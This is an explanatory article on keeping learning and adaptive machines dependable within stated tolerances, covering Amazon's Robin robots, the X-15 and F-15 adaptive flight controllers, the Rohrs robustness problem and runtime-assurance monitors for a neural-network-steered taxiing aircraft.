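# Keeping Self-Evolving Autonomous Machines Dependable Within Stated Tolerances

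## What a self-evolving machine is and what a tolerance means

A self-evolving machine is one whose behaviour changes after release. It may learn, adapt to new conditions, edit its own software or receive repeated updates from its manufacturer. Examples include driverless cars, many robots, some medical software and AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision). Engineers normally test a machine before release and then rely on the results for years. This is risky with a self-evolving machine, because its behaviour may have changed since the test.

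Robin is Amazon's fleet of package-sorting robot arms. Each arm uses suction cups to lift packages one at a time from a jumbled pile on a conveyor belt, and sets each one on a small mobile robot that drives it away. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) reported that the fleet handled up to 5 million packages a day. Any pile offers many possible picks, each defined by a contact point, an angle of approach and a choice of suction cups. A learned model estimates the probability that each pick will succeed, using measured features such as the package's height, how closely its surface fits a flat plane, and how many suction cups would touch it. Software checks the picks for reach and collisions in order of estimated probability, highest first, and the arm carries out the first one that passes.

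The model learned from the fleet's logs of about 395,000 past picks and their outcomes. About 15% of those picks were failures, a far higher rate than on the warehouse floor, because the engineers oversampled failures to give the model enough examples to learn from. When Li and colleagues retrained the model on more recent logs, it performed better.

### Four kinds of change

Suppose Amazon had trained the model once and then left it alone. Engineers call such a model frozen because its parameters, the numbers that training sets, no longer change while it is in use. A frozen model does not evolve, but Robin's workcells differ in their arms and work surfaces, and new hardware brought new gripping tools during the deployment. A frozen model can get worse in these conditions, so a frozen model in a changing world still counts as a case of change.

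Periodic updates are the most common remedy. Engineers gather recent logs, train a new version away from the warehouse floor, and release it when they are satisfied with it. Robin's retraining fits this pattern, and so does later work on the same fleet. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2025) adds a model that adjusts the candidate picks themselves and improves the choice of suction cups. Over more than 2 million picks in test workcells, the model cut failures by 20% compared with a baseline that chose its candidates by hand-written rules. The machine does not change between releases, so its maker can test a fixed version.

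Online learning removes that pause because the machine changes its parameters during operation, using the data it encounters. *Picking a Conveyor Clean by an Autonomously Learning Robot* (2015) describes an early example, a robot that started with a few hard-coded rules and no learned knowledge. In one experiment it retrained after every 100 attempts, and in another every 10 seconds, each time on all its attempts so far. Its success rate climbed quickly, but no engineer can inspect a new version every 10 seconds.

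Recent fleets fall somewhere between periodic updates and online learning. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 robots pool their runs to retrain a shared policy (the learned rule that turns camera images and an instruction into movements) while they keep working, so two robots may run different versions at the same time. People label each run as a success or a failure and reset the scene. The training software takes up to three seconds of each failed run, from shortly before it ended, and searches the successful runs for similar stretches. It gives those stretches extra weight in training, so the robots practise copying successful movements from situations similar to those that preceded failures. On a phone-packaging task, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) describes a similar loop that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a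 policy on the outcomes of its actions rather than on good examples to imitate.

The last kind of change is self-modification, in which a machine rewrites its own memory, tools or code. So far, mostly software agents do this. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) sorts them by what changes: the underlying model, the memory, the tools, or the workflow that connects them. A warehouse machine might record which packages slipped and write itself a new gripping routine. Its behaviour may then change considerably while its parameters stay fixed. In one experiment in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026), an agent system that kept revising its workflow to handle hard tasks accumulated detours and ended with a more complicated procedure than a variant designed to preserve its existing abilities.

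Usage varies. EU machinery law refers to "self-evolving behaviour", while *The Vision of Self-Evolving Computing Systems* (Weyns, Bäck and colleagues, 2022) reserves the term for a more ambitious system, one that redesigns its own architecture when it meets conditions its builders did not anticipate. It would test new designs in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) until one worked. The paper calls a system self-adaptive if it only adjusts itself within its operational domain, the conditions in which its builders meant it to achieve its goals. The operating envelope is much the same idea. It is the set of conditions for which engineers designed and assessed a machine. Robin's envelope includes a conveyor belt that stands still during the pick. An arm that learned to pick from a moving belt would have left its envelope, even if it picked well.

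### Dependability and resilience

Better average performance is not the same thing as being fit to rely on. The usual word for the latter is dependability, and the usual definitions come from Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004). Dependability is the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted. They add a second definition that gives a criterion for deciding: a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. So a dependable machine may fail, a point that the slides of ReSIST's *Second Open Workshop*, a meeting of a European research network on resilient computing, make explicitly. Robin can drop a package now and then and still be dependable. The word covers five attributes, which look like this for a warehouse arm:

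- Availability is readiness for correct service. The arm is running when packages arrive.
- Reliability is continuity of correct service. Once running, the arm keeps placing packages without a failure.
- Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings. The arm does not strike anyone.
- Integrity is the absence of improper alterations. Nobody tampers with the model, or with the logs from which it learns.
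- Maintainability is the ability to undergo modification and repair. Engineers can replace a bad version of the model, or bring back the old one.

Laprie notes in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* that these attributes tend to conflict. For example, an arm that stops whenever anything looks odd is safer but less available.

Integrity and maintainability are especially hard to ensure in a machine that learns, because every retraining is an alteration, and someone or something has to judge whether it is proper. In the life cycle that Avizienis and colleagues describe, development ends and use begins when the system is judged to have passed its acceptance tests. They count any later modification as maintenance, and maintenance as a form of development, so development never stops for a robot that retrains every 10 seconds. The acceptance test therefore has to be applied to each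 proposed change before it replaces the current version.

Laprie defined resilience in 2008 as the persistence of dependability when facing changes. He sorts changes by their nature (functional, environmental or technological), by whether anyone foresaw them or could have, and by how fast they happen, from seconds to years. He concludes that if a system changes continuously, its makers have to supplement their pre-deployment checks with checks in operation. *How Resilient is your computer system?* calls a system resilient when changes do not invalidate its dependability mechanisms. For example, if a barrier halts the arm whenever someone steps into its workcell, retraining the pick model does not affect the barrier, but mounting a longer arm may reduce the protection it gives.

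### The parts of a tolerance

The phrase "more frequent or more severe than is acceptable" is useful only once somebody defines what is acceptable. *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* (Rueß, 2022) sets the goal that learning machines should be "dependable, safe, and predictable (up to quantified tolerances)" even in messy surroundings. A checkable tolerance needs four parts: a quantity, a limit on it, the conditions under which the limit must hold, and the confidence the maker claims. A tolerance for a Robin-like arm might read as follows, with invented figures.

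*In any 30 days, the arm drops at most 1 in 100 of the packages it tries to pick, working from a stationary belt, with its present suction tool, on boxes and bags of up to 10 kg. The maker claims this with 95% confidence.*

The quantity is the share of attempted picks that end in a drop. Li and colleagues distinguish holding failures, in which the arm loses the package, from planning failures, in which the software finds no workable pick. An arm could meet the 1% limit on drops by refusing every awkward package, but planning failures would rise and people would have to sort the refused packages by hand. A sensible maker would therefore also state a tolerance for refusals.

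The conditions are all or part of the operating envelope, written into the claim. The tolerance does not cover what happens if the arm is given a 15 kg box. Avizienis and colleagues say that a specification should give the acceptable frequency and severity of failures for stated classes of faults and a given environment of use, which is close to these first three parts.

Confidence is the easiest part of a tolerance to leave out. *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports 120 phone-packaging trials for each policy, so a success rate of 98.3% means 118 successes and 2 failures, an observed failure rate of 1.7%. But a policy that failed about 5% of the time would produce two failures or fewer in roughly one out of twenty such sets of trials. With 95% confidence, then, the trials show only that the failure rate is below about 5%. Even that holds only if the trials were independent and the test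 robots typical, and there were only two test robots, neither of which had supplied training data. Establishing a lower failure rate takes many more trials. *The Need for a Meta-Architecture for Robot Autonomy* (Muñoz Gutiérrez and Steinbauer-Wagner, 2022) reports the view of a US National Research Council committee that where people need high dependability, tests are not sufficient evidence without analysis of the design.

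### Each action, the average, the whole life

The arm's 1% limit is an average. Other limits have to hold every time, such as a rule that the arm never moves into a space where a person is standing. *Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2018) separates critical properties, which a system must never violate, from best-effort properties, where it may trade one good against another. *A Taxonomy of Uncertainty for Dynamically Adaptive Systems* (Ramirez, Jensen and Cheng) makes a similar division for an automated car, which must always stay in its lane and keep a safe distance but may fall short of its target speed for a time.

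Average availability doesn't specify when failures happen. According to Laprie's table, 99% availability allows about 3 days and 16 hours of outage a year, and 99.999% allows about 5 minutes. At 99%, the outages could have little effect on a warehouse if they were scattered across the year in minutes, but they would be more disruptive if they all fell in the week before Christmas, even though the yearly average would be the same.

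For severe harm, people usually care whether it happens at all during the machine's working life. If each pick carries a probability p of a serious accident and the arm makes N independent picks in its life, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at one in 100 million and 10 million picks, this is just under 10%. If the arm evolves and one version, a hundred times more dangerous per pick, runs for 100,000 picks before somebody withdraws it, the lifetime risk rises to about 18%, even though that version made only 1% of the arm's picks. A limit on the whole operating life therefore has to cover every version the machine will ever run, including versions that do not exist when the maker signs the claim.

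### Dependable without being predictable

The example of Robin suggests that people can trust a machine without knowing what it will do next. Hardly anyone looking at a heap of forty packages could say which one the arm will take first, and after retraining it may well take a different one. Neither fact matters for the tolerance, which concerns the share of packages the arm drops, not the order in which it picks them.

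The learned model only ranks the candidates. A separate step, which does not depend on the ranking, checks each candidate for collisions before the arm moves. Even if the model changed every night, a colliding pick would still fail the check, provided the check is sound and nobody has altered it. Sifakis describes the same split in an automatic train shuttle, where a controller fixed in advance handles safety while other software computes commands on the spot to suit the load and the passengers' comfort.

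A machine may be free only in respects that nobody has a reason to bound. People who work beside a robot arm, for example, need to know roughly where it will go, so the tolerance has to cover its path. Working out which respects need no bound is harder than it sounds.

### Three ways a test result lapses

Suppose the arm has passed its tests and the maker has signed the claim. The test results can stop being good evidence because the machine changes, the environment changes, or the specification left something out.

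A machine that has changed is no longer the machine that anyone tested. Makers often assume the new version is better because it has learned from more data, and it may be. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) describes ROBO-COP, a robot system that retrains its policy on its own runs but checks each update before adopting it. Over ten simulated tasks, its success rate in held-out trials was 9.0 percentage points higher than with a frozen policy. Retraining on a fixed schedule with no check gained 1.0 point. On three tasks where the frozen policy already did well, ROBO-COP left it unchanged. On a physical robot, forcing through an update that ROBO-COP had rejected made performance worse. Most of this evidence comes from simulation, and checking takes time and money, but the gap between 9.0 and 1.0 points is a strong argument for an acceptance test on every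 change.

Drift is a change in the environment that alters, over time, the inputs a model receives or the relation between those inputs and the right answer. Inputs drift when, for example, a holiday season brings many more soft bags and fewer boxes. The chance of lifting a given bag stays the same, but if bags are harder to hold, the overall drop rate rises. Drift in the relation is harder to detect. Suppose a seller starts packing heavy bottles at one end of the same carton. The cameras record an identical box and the model gives an identical estimate, but the grip fails more often. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their features do not capture weight distribution inside the package, so their model could miss this kind of drift.

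The two need different checks. A runtime monitor, a component that checks during operation whether a stated condition still holds, can detect more bags from the camera images alone. It can detect the bottles only by comparing predictions with outcomes. A warehouse has the advantage that those outcomes are available almost at once. Some of Robin's improvement on fresh logs may have come from having more data, since the newer training set held 395,000 picks and the older one about 230,000. The improvement therefore doesn't prove that drift had set in.

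A specification can also omit something important. Avizienis and colleagues count it as a failure when a service departs from its specification, and also when the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. Ramirez and colleagues give an example from their automated car. One requirement tells the cruise control to disengage and alert the driver if it cannot keep a safe distance. No requirement covers the lane-keeping module in that situation, so it might keep steering or stop steering, and either would be consistent with the specification. Such a failure can happen without any change in the machine or the world, because the test did not cover the behavior that went wrong.

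Learning can make an omission worse. A Robin arm sometimes lifts two packages at once, which the engineers class as a separate type of failure. If the logs recorded these picks as successes because nothing fell, retraining would steer the arm towards double picks while the drop rate still looked excellent.

Hezavehi, Weyns and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems*, asked 51 researchers what makes uncertainty difficult to handle in safety-critical self-adaptive systems. The most common answer, chosen by 44 of them (86%), was providing assurances that a system meets its goals. Respondents could choose any number of answers, so this doesn't show that they considered assurance the hardest challenge. More than half also chose each of the others listed. According to Rueß, one reason for the difficulty is that established safety practice, including the main standards for aircraft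 and car software, assumes a deterministic system (one that always responds to the same input in the same way) in a well-defined setting, usually with a person ready to take over, as a pilot does from an autopilot.

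## The X-15 and NASA's F-15, two aircraft whose controllers adapted in flight

A flight controller turns the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. It compares the motion the pilot asked for with the motion the sensors measure, and multiplies the difference by a number, the gain, to decide how far to move the surfaces. A high gain makes the aircraft follow commands closely, but too high a gain makes it overcorrect and start to oscillate. The best gain depends on how hard the air pushes on the surfaces, which varies with speed and altitude. Engineers usually work out a schedule of gains for different speeds and altitudes in advance, whereas an adaptive controller finds its own gains during the flight.

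In 2006 NASA flew an F-15 with an online learning controller that could change its parameters 80 times a second. That is too fast to run an acceptance test on each change, so engineers examine the rule that makes the changes. They try to prove before the aircraft flies that the rule cannot push the aircraft's errors past a known limit.

### Model-reference adaptive control

Lavretsky (2024), in *Adaptive Control*, a lecture course by a Boeing engineer, starts with systems described by a single equation, and one equation is enough to show how the method works. Let x be the pitch rate, the speed at which the aircraft's nose rises or falls, and suppose that

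dx/dt = ax + u

where u is the effect of the control surfaces and a is a constant that nobody knows exactly. If a is positive, the aircraft is unstable without a controller.

The designer writes down a reference model, an equation for how the aircraft ought to respond to the pilot's command r:

dm/dt = −2m + 2r

Here m is the ideal pitch rate, which closes in on the commanded value with a time constant of half a second. The controller applies u = −kx + 2r. If the gain k were equal to a + 2, the aircraft would behave exactly like the model. Since a is unknown, the controller starts from a guess at k and corrects it using the tracking error e = x − m:

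dk/dt = γex

The constant γ (gamma) sets how fast the controller adapts. If the nose is rising faster than the model's, x and e are both positive, so k grows and the controller damps the motion more strongly.

The proof that this works uses a method of the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, which is to find a quantity that can never increase, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. Here the quantity is V = e² + g²/γ, where g is the gap between k and its ideal value. The equations above give dV/dt = −4e², because the designer chose the update rule so that the terms containing g cancel. V can therefore never exceed its starting value, and if the aircraft and the model start out together, the tracking error can never exceed the initial gap divided by the square root of γ. If the first guess at the gain is wrong by 3 and γ is 9, the pitch rate always stays within 1 degree per second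 of the model's, whatever the pilot commands. Barbalat's lemma then shows that the error tends to zero if the commands are bounded, although the gain need not reach its ideal value.

The result is a tolerance with a quantity and a limit, and it is certain as long as its conditions hold. There are a lot of conditions:

- The equation has the right form, so the aircraft responds to u at once, with no lag in the actuators and no bending of the structure.
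- The unknown a stays constant.
- The sensor is exact and no gust disturbs the aircraft.
- The control surfaces can deliver whatever u the controller asks for.
- The designer knows how strongly the surfaces act, or at least in which direction.

### How the X-15 set its gain

The X-15 was a rocket plane that a B-52 bomber carried to about 45,000 feet and released. It then climbed above nearly all the atmosphere and glided back, so the air pressure on its control surfaces dropped from high to almost nothing and rose again within minutes. Pilots selected fixed gains on two of the three aircraft. The third, the X-15-3, had Honeywell's MH-96 adaptive controller.

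The MH-96 had reference models much like the one above, with a time constant of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. Its rule for changing the gain was different, and it had no Lyapunov proof. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the controller raised the gain until the system oscillated at the edge of instability. A circuit called the gain changer measured this oscillation and adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset level. The engineers didn't need accurate aerodynamic data or a schedule of gains, because the controller found the highest usable gain by experiment.

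The system worked well for years and flew 65 times. NASA judged it better than the fixed-gain controllers for flights out of the atmosphere, because it damped oscillations earlier in the re-entry. Elsewhere the pilots rated the two about equally. Adaptation also compensated for faults. Eight electronic components failed during the programme without affecting performance in flight, and only maintenance technicians found the failures. The controller also corrected changes of trim so smoothly that pilots no longer felt the aircraft respond when the landing gear came down, which made some of them uneasy.

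Adaptation helped most during re-entry, which was also when the rule was weakest. At high altitude the control surfaces had almost no effect, so the gain rose to its maximum. As the aircraft descended, the surfaces became effective again and the gain should have fallen at once. But the mechanical linkages had some play, and no oscillation appeared until a disturbance was big enough to take it up, so the gain stayed too high until then.

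A large or rapid command could cause worse trouble by saturating the electronics, which held the signal at its upper limit. The gain changer could then no longer detect the small oscillation, so it raised the gain when it should have lowered it. Once the loop became unstable, the surfaces swung back and forth at their top speed of 26 degrees per second and the oscillation sustained itself. The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so if pitch used up all their movement, the pilot had no roll control. This happened briefly on two flights, and the pilots recovered.

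Before the accident, the MH-96 had flown 64 times without the loss of an aircraft. If those flights had been independent and alike, they would have shown with 95% confidence only that the chance of a loss was below about 4.6% per flight.

### The flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams flew the X-15-3 that day with a full schedule of experiments. One was a motor-driven probe in the right wingtip pod, which had never operated on a high-altitude flight. According to Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, the probe's motor began arcing one minute after release, at about 90,000 feet, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for the next 2 minutes and 46 seconds. Managers had not required environmental tests of the probe because they did not class it as critical to flight.

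Adams reported warning lights for a computer and his instruments, then the loss of his pitch and roll dampers. While he rocked the wings in a planned manoeuvre, the nose began to drift slowly to the right. The ground controller kept telling him he was in good shape. Near the top of the climb, at about 266,000 feet, Adams switched to direct control of the small rockets that turn the aircraft where the air is too thin for the control surfaces to work. He said the aircraft seemed "squirrelly", and 22 seconds later he reported a spin.

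Adams came out of the spin into an upside-down dive. The MH-96 began to oscillate 44 seconds after the arcing ended, driving the control surfaces to their limits at their maximum rate. NASA traces this to the saturation problem known from earlier flights. The aircraft could not damp its own motions, and the loads exceeded the strength of the structure. It began to break up 17 seconds after the oscillation started, and Adams died. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the first and only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller.

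It is less certain how much disorientation contributed. The official Air Force and NASA investigation, which reported in January 1968, suggested that Adams was prone to a form of vertigo. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that the board recommended screening future X-15 pilots for it. Barshi and colleagues treat the vertigo as speculation and find no evidence that it impaired his flying during the climb or the experiments. They note that his main attitude instrument had two modes, and that his movements of the left-hand stick fit a pilot who was reading it in its usual mode when it was in the other one. If they are right, he was confused about the aircraft's attitude because of the display's design and a very heavy workload, rather than vertigo.

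Barshi and colleagues also conclude that Adams would probably have prevented the final oscillation if he had disengaged the MH-96 when he took direct control, as the procedure required. He seems to have forgotten. Protection against a misbehaving adaptive controller therefore depended on a manual step by a pilot who was already dealing with several malfunctions. Runtime assurance addresses this sort of problem by using a monitor to switch away from such a controller automatically.

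### Flying the accident again in simulation

Forty years later, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the X-15 and the MH-96 in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*. They modeled the electrical trouble as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface, 80 seconds into the run. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees in heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb, and went into a spin with the gain oscillating. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or Adams's recovery from the spin.

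They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller and repeated the failure. The aircraft stayed stable and completed the flight with almost its normal accuracy, though its control surfaces were at or near their limits for long periods. The new controller measured more of the aircraft's motion, accounted for the coupling between pitch, roll and yaw, and worked on top of a well-designed conventional controller. It also handled saturation explicitly, by calculating how much of the tracking error arose because a surface had reached its limit and adapting only to the rest. The researchers returned to the accident in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), which presents a controller of the same family, again supported by a Lyapunov argument.

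The earlier paper claims that with such a controller all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely. This goes well beyond its evidence, a simulation of one kind of failure on one planned path, with software in place of the pilot. The simulated fault was permanent and affected one control surface, whereas the real fault ended before the dive and also affected the instruments Adams was flying by. The paper's equations limit how far the control surfaces can move but not how fast, while NASA's account of the instability depends heavily on the limit on their speed. The stability result behind the design, from Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky's *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, holds only when the commands vary slowly enough. The simulation is still good evidence that the MH-96 was a poor design by later standards.

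### The Rohrs counterexample

By the early 1980s, theorists had stability proofs for a wide class of adaptive controllers. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) examined how these controllers behave when two of the usual assumptions fail. Real machines have unmodelled dynamics, which are fast effects such as actuator lag that the designer's equation leaves out, and disturbances that no sensor can separate from the real signal. They found that the equations governing the errors contained two elements with infinite gain, so a modest persistent input, even an ordinary sinusoidal command at certain frequencies, could produce a response with no upper limit.

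The pitch controller described above shows how a disturbance can do this. In this invented example, a is 1, γ is 9, and the sensor reads 1 degree per second too high. The pilot commands nothing, so r and m are zero and the tracking error is the measured pitch rate. The update rule multiplies the measured rate by itself, and a square is never negative, so the gain can only rise. A higher gain shrinks the measured error but never removes it, so the gain keeps rising without end, though more and more slowly.

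This would do little harm if the designer's equation were exact. But if the equation leaves out two lags of a twentieth of a second each, one in the actuator and one in the sensor, the loop becomes unstable once the gain passes about 36. Starting from its ideal value of 3, the gain reaches that level in about 27 minutes, in calm air with nobody touching the stick. The measured error is tiny for most of that time, so an engineer who checked only the error would think the controller was doing very well.

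The finding was controversial. A journal published the paper two years later (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985), with a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström and an editor's note that the paper had stirred discussion among specialists for years. The theorems were correct, but real aircraft did not meet their conditions.

### Three repairs and what they cost

Engineers responded by restraining the update rule. One restraint, called a dead zone, switches adaptation off while the error is small. In the pitch example, a dead zone of 0.2 degrees per second stops the gain at 6, far below the point of instability. However, the controller then never corrects errors smaller than 0.2 degrees per second. The designer also has to know roughly how large the disturbances will be to make the dead zone wide enough. A dead zone of 0.02 degrees per second would let the gain climb to 51, past the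 point of instability.

Leakage adds a term that constantly pulls the gain back towards zero or some other safe value, so that it can't drift upwards forever. But in calm flight, when there is little error to push the gain up, this pull gradually undoes the controller's adaptation. The aircraft in the example needs a gain above 1 to be stable. If the gain leaks below that, the aircraft starts to diverge, and only the growing error brings the gain back up.

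Parameter projection keeps each parameter inside a range that the designer sets in advance. If the range for the gain ends at 20, the gain cannot drift past 20, but the controller also cannot compensate for damage that calls for a gain of 25. The designer must therefore know a range that contains the right gain and excludes the unstable ones. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, uses projection to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear systems that do not change over time and whose whole state the sensors can measure. An X-15 during re-entry is not linear, and its dynamics change over time. An MIT thesis, *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, notes that engineers lacked practically useful stability margins for adaptive systems long after the theory's foundations were in place. A stability margin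 is the amount of unmodelled lag or extra gain that a system can withstand, and a designer needs one to write a tolerance.

### The F-15 with a frozen stabilator

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System used all three restraints in some form. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes a heavily modified F-15 with a conventional controller, reference models for pitch and roll, and three small neural networks. The networks added corrections to the controller's pitch, roll and yaw commands. They were much simpler than the networks in current AI systems. Each multiplied a handful of inputs by adjustable weights and summed the results, with 23 weights in all. The weights changed in response to tracking errors, so the system did not have to identify what had broken.

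The engineers set the dead zones at 120% of the errors they saw during moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator. The networks therefore learned only from errors larger than a healthy aircraft would normally produce. The leakage term grew and shrank with the error, which reduces forgetting in calm flight. Fixed limits on the weights, a simpler method similar to projection, restricted the networks' authority. The networks ran on a separate research computer with no backup, while the flight-critical computers held further limits and safety monitors.

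To simulate a failure in the test, software froze the left stabilator, one of the two movable tail surfaces that provide most of the aircraft's pitch and roll control. A pitch command then produced only half the expected pitching force, along with a strong roll. In flight without adaptation, moving the stick forwards or backwards rolled the aircraft more than it pitched it.

Two test pilots flew in formation with another aircraft, a task that demands constant small corrections. They flew it with the aircraft healthy, with the failure, and with the failure and the networks engaged. The networks generally improved the pitch response. In roll, however, they introduced a tendency to pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses fall out of step and amplify each other.

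The standard proof does not rule this out, because it treats the pilot's command as an outside input that the controller has to follow. A pilot in formation reacts to everything the aircraft does and so forms part of a second loop, which the proof does not cover. The project also had only part of the tolerance it needed. Test engineers had an established envelope for pitch produced by pitch commands and roll produced by roll commands, within which pilots cannot notice a deviation from the ideal response. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found no accepted criterion for unwanted roll from a pitch command, so they could show whether this coupling had decreased but not whether it had decreased enough.

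In a second set of flights, engineers made the same aircraft less stable in pitch. Bosworth explains that they did this by changing how strongly its canards, small extra wings near the nose, responded to the angle of the oncoming air. Adaptation improved the stability margins in these flights.

Engineers later used the Rohrs problem as a benchmark in flight tests of a small unmanned aircraft, adding dynamics that the controller's designers had not modelled. The controller was of a type known as L1, which filters fast variations out of the adaptive correction before they reach the actuators. The aircraft stayed stable and its performance remained predictable. In about 2016, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight*, the US Air Force Test Pilot School validated an adaptive controller from the University of Illinois intended for any aircraft with electronic controls. The base calls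 it much more robust than the X-15's controller, but makes the claim in a photo caption, without measurements.

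## A taxiing aircraft steered by a neural network under a safety monitor

On the X-15-3, the pilot had to disengage the adaptive controller. Runtime assurance gives this job to a monitor. When the machine comes close to a safety limit, the monitor switches control from a learned component that nobody can fully verify to a simpler one that engineers have verified. The engineers then have to prove only that the monitor and the simpler component keep the machine safe whatever the learned component does.

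Several groups have tried using a safety monitor on an unmanned aircraft whose neural network steers it along a runway using a camera. DARPA, the US defence research agency, paid for much of the work through its Assured Autonomy programme. The network learns offline from labelled images and does not change while the aircraft taxis. However, its makers trained several versions, and a retrained network may behave differently from the one that passed the tests.

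### A network that estimates two numbers

*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes a system in which a camera on the wing, pointed towards the aircraft's nose, supplies images to a neural network. The network has about 100 layers and more than 2 million parameters. From each image, it estimates the cross-track error (the horizontal distance between the nose wheel and the runway centreline) and the heading error (the angle between the direction the aircraft points and the direction of the runway). A conventional controller uses both estimates to steer.

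Aviation's usual software rules do not suit such a network. Under DO-178C, the main guidance for airborne software, makers must show that a program meets its requirements and does nothing else. They derive tests from the requirements, then look for code the tests never exercised, which might do something nobody asked for. Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, points out that the equivalent check on a neural network, whether the tests activate every neuron, is easy to pass and means little. A network's code mostly multiplies and adds. The network's behaviour depends on its parameters, and nobody can trace one of 2 million parameters back to a requirement.

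### Simplex and the ASTM standard

Control engineers proposed a way around this problem, called Simplex, in 1998, and the computer scientist Lui Sha applied it to aerospace in 2001. Sha described his approach as "using simplicity to control complexity". In his version, a high-performance controller normally runs the machine and a simple, thoroughly checked controller protects it (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, *ASTM F3269*).

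ASTM F3269 is an industry standard that applies the idea to unmanned aircraft. ASTM published it in 2017 and issued a second edition, ASTM (2021), which Nagarajan and colleagues helped to write. "Complex function" is the standard's term for the part that nobody can fully assure, which in the taxiing aircraft is the network. A safety monitor observes the aircraft's behaviour, the network's output or both. The recovery function is a verified fallback, such as braking to a halt, and a switch determines whether the network's commands or the recovery function's commands reach the aircraft.

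Engineers first set the limit that the aircraft must not cross. They then work out the safe set, which contains every combination of position, heading and speed from which the fallback can still keep the aircraft inside the limit. The monitor must switch to the fallback while the aircraft is in the safe set, so the switching line always lies some way inside the limit.

A calculation with invented figures shows how far inside the limit the monitor has to switch to the fallback. An aircraft rolls at 10 m/s with its nose pointing 10 degrees away from the runway's direction, so it moves sideways at 10 × sin 10°, or 1.74 m/s. If the sensors, monitor and brakes together take 0.5 seconds to respond, the aircraft moves 0.87 m sideways before it starts to brake. Braking at 3 m/s², it needs another 16.7 m to stop, and if its heading stays the same, 2.9 m of that is sideways. The total sideways movement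 is about 3.8 m, and if the monitor's position estimate can be wrong by 1 m, the margin has to be 4.8 m. If the limit is 10 m from the centreline, the monitor therefore has to switch at 5.2 m.

Halving the speed cuts the stopping distance to a quarter, which reduces the sideways movement to about 1.2 m. The monitor could then wait until the aircraft was 7.8 m from the centreline before stopping it. Slowing down is therefore a useful step between carrying on and stopping.

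The standard also requires the monitor, switch and fallback to meet the same level of assurance that the complex function would have needed. It requires the aircraft to have a monitor that can detect misbehaviour, and a fallback that is safe, in every condition in which the network may operate. If either is missing for some condition, the designers must build it or forbid operation in that condition.

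### The demonstration on Boeing's taxiing platform

Collins Aerospace worked with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota to apply this design to Boeing's Deep Taxi system. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) lists two safety requirements: the aircraft has to stay on the runway or taxiway, and it should not stop on the runway unnecessarily. The two conflict because the easiest way to keep an aircraft on the runway is to stop it at the slightest doubt.

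Three monitors estimate the cross-track error without using the network:

- The GPS monitor adds up the velocity that the satellite receiver measures. It is the preferred source.
- The computer vision monitor finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or has the larger estimated error, and it also corrects the GPS monitor's position.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, starting from the best estimate of the other two. The system uses it only when both of those are unavailable.

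This order makes sense because small errors accumulate. In a hypothetical case, a velocity reading that is off by 0.05 m/s makes the position off by 1.5 m after 30 seconds. An acceleration reading that is off by 0.01 m/s² makes it off by 4.5 m in the same time, because the error accumulates first in the velocity and then in the position.

A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data. The system uses this check to decide when to return full control to the network after a temporary intervention.

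A component called the contingency manager checks the aircraft's position, and where it would stop if it braked, against the edges of the permitted area. It then commands the aircraft to travel at normal speed, slow down or stop. Slowing down gives the network time to improve its estimate and the monitors time to reduce their uncertainty, so the aircraft stops less often. Software generated the contingency manager and the monitor selector from formal specifications, along with proofs that both were correct.

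To test the design, the team deliberately used badly trained networks. One trained only on morning images had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another trained only on afternoon images had to steer at noon. In both cases the monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer reports individual runs, not a failure rate over many runs, so the demonstration makes it plausible that the design works but does not establish a tolerance with a stated confidence.

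In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann looked more closely at where such a network fails. They ran a similar system in a flight simulator under many conditions, using a statistical model to choose new conditions near the boundary between safe and unsafe. The network had been trained on images taken at 9:00. It did well around noon, but after 14:00 the aircraft's own shadow fell across the runway in front of the camera, and the system effectively stopped working. They therefore added a rule that the network may steer only between 9:00 and 14:30, even though performance begins to drop at 14:00.

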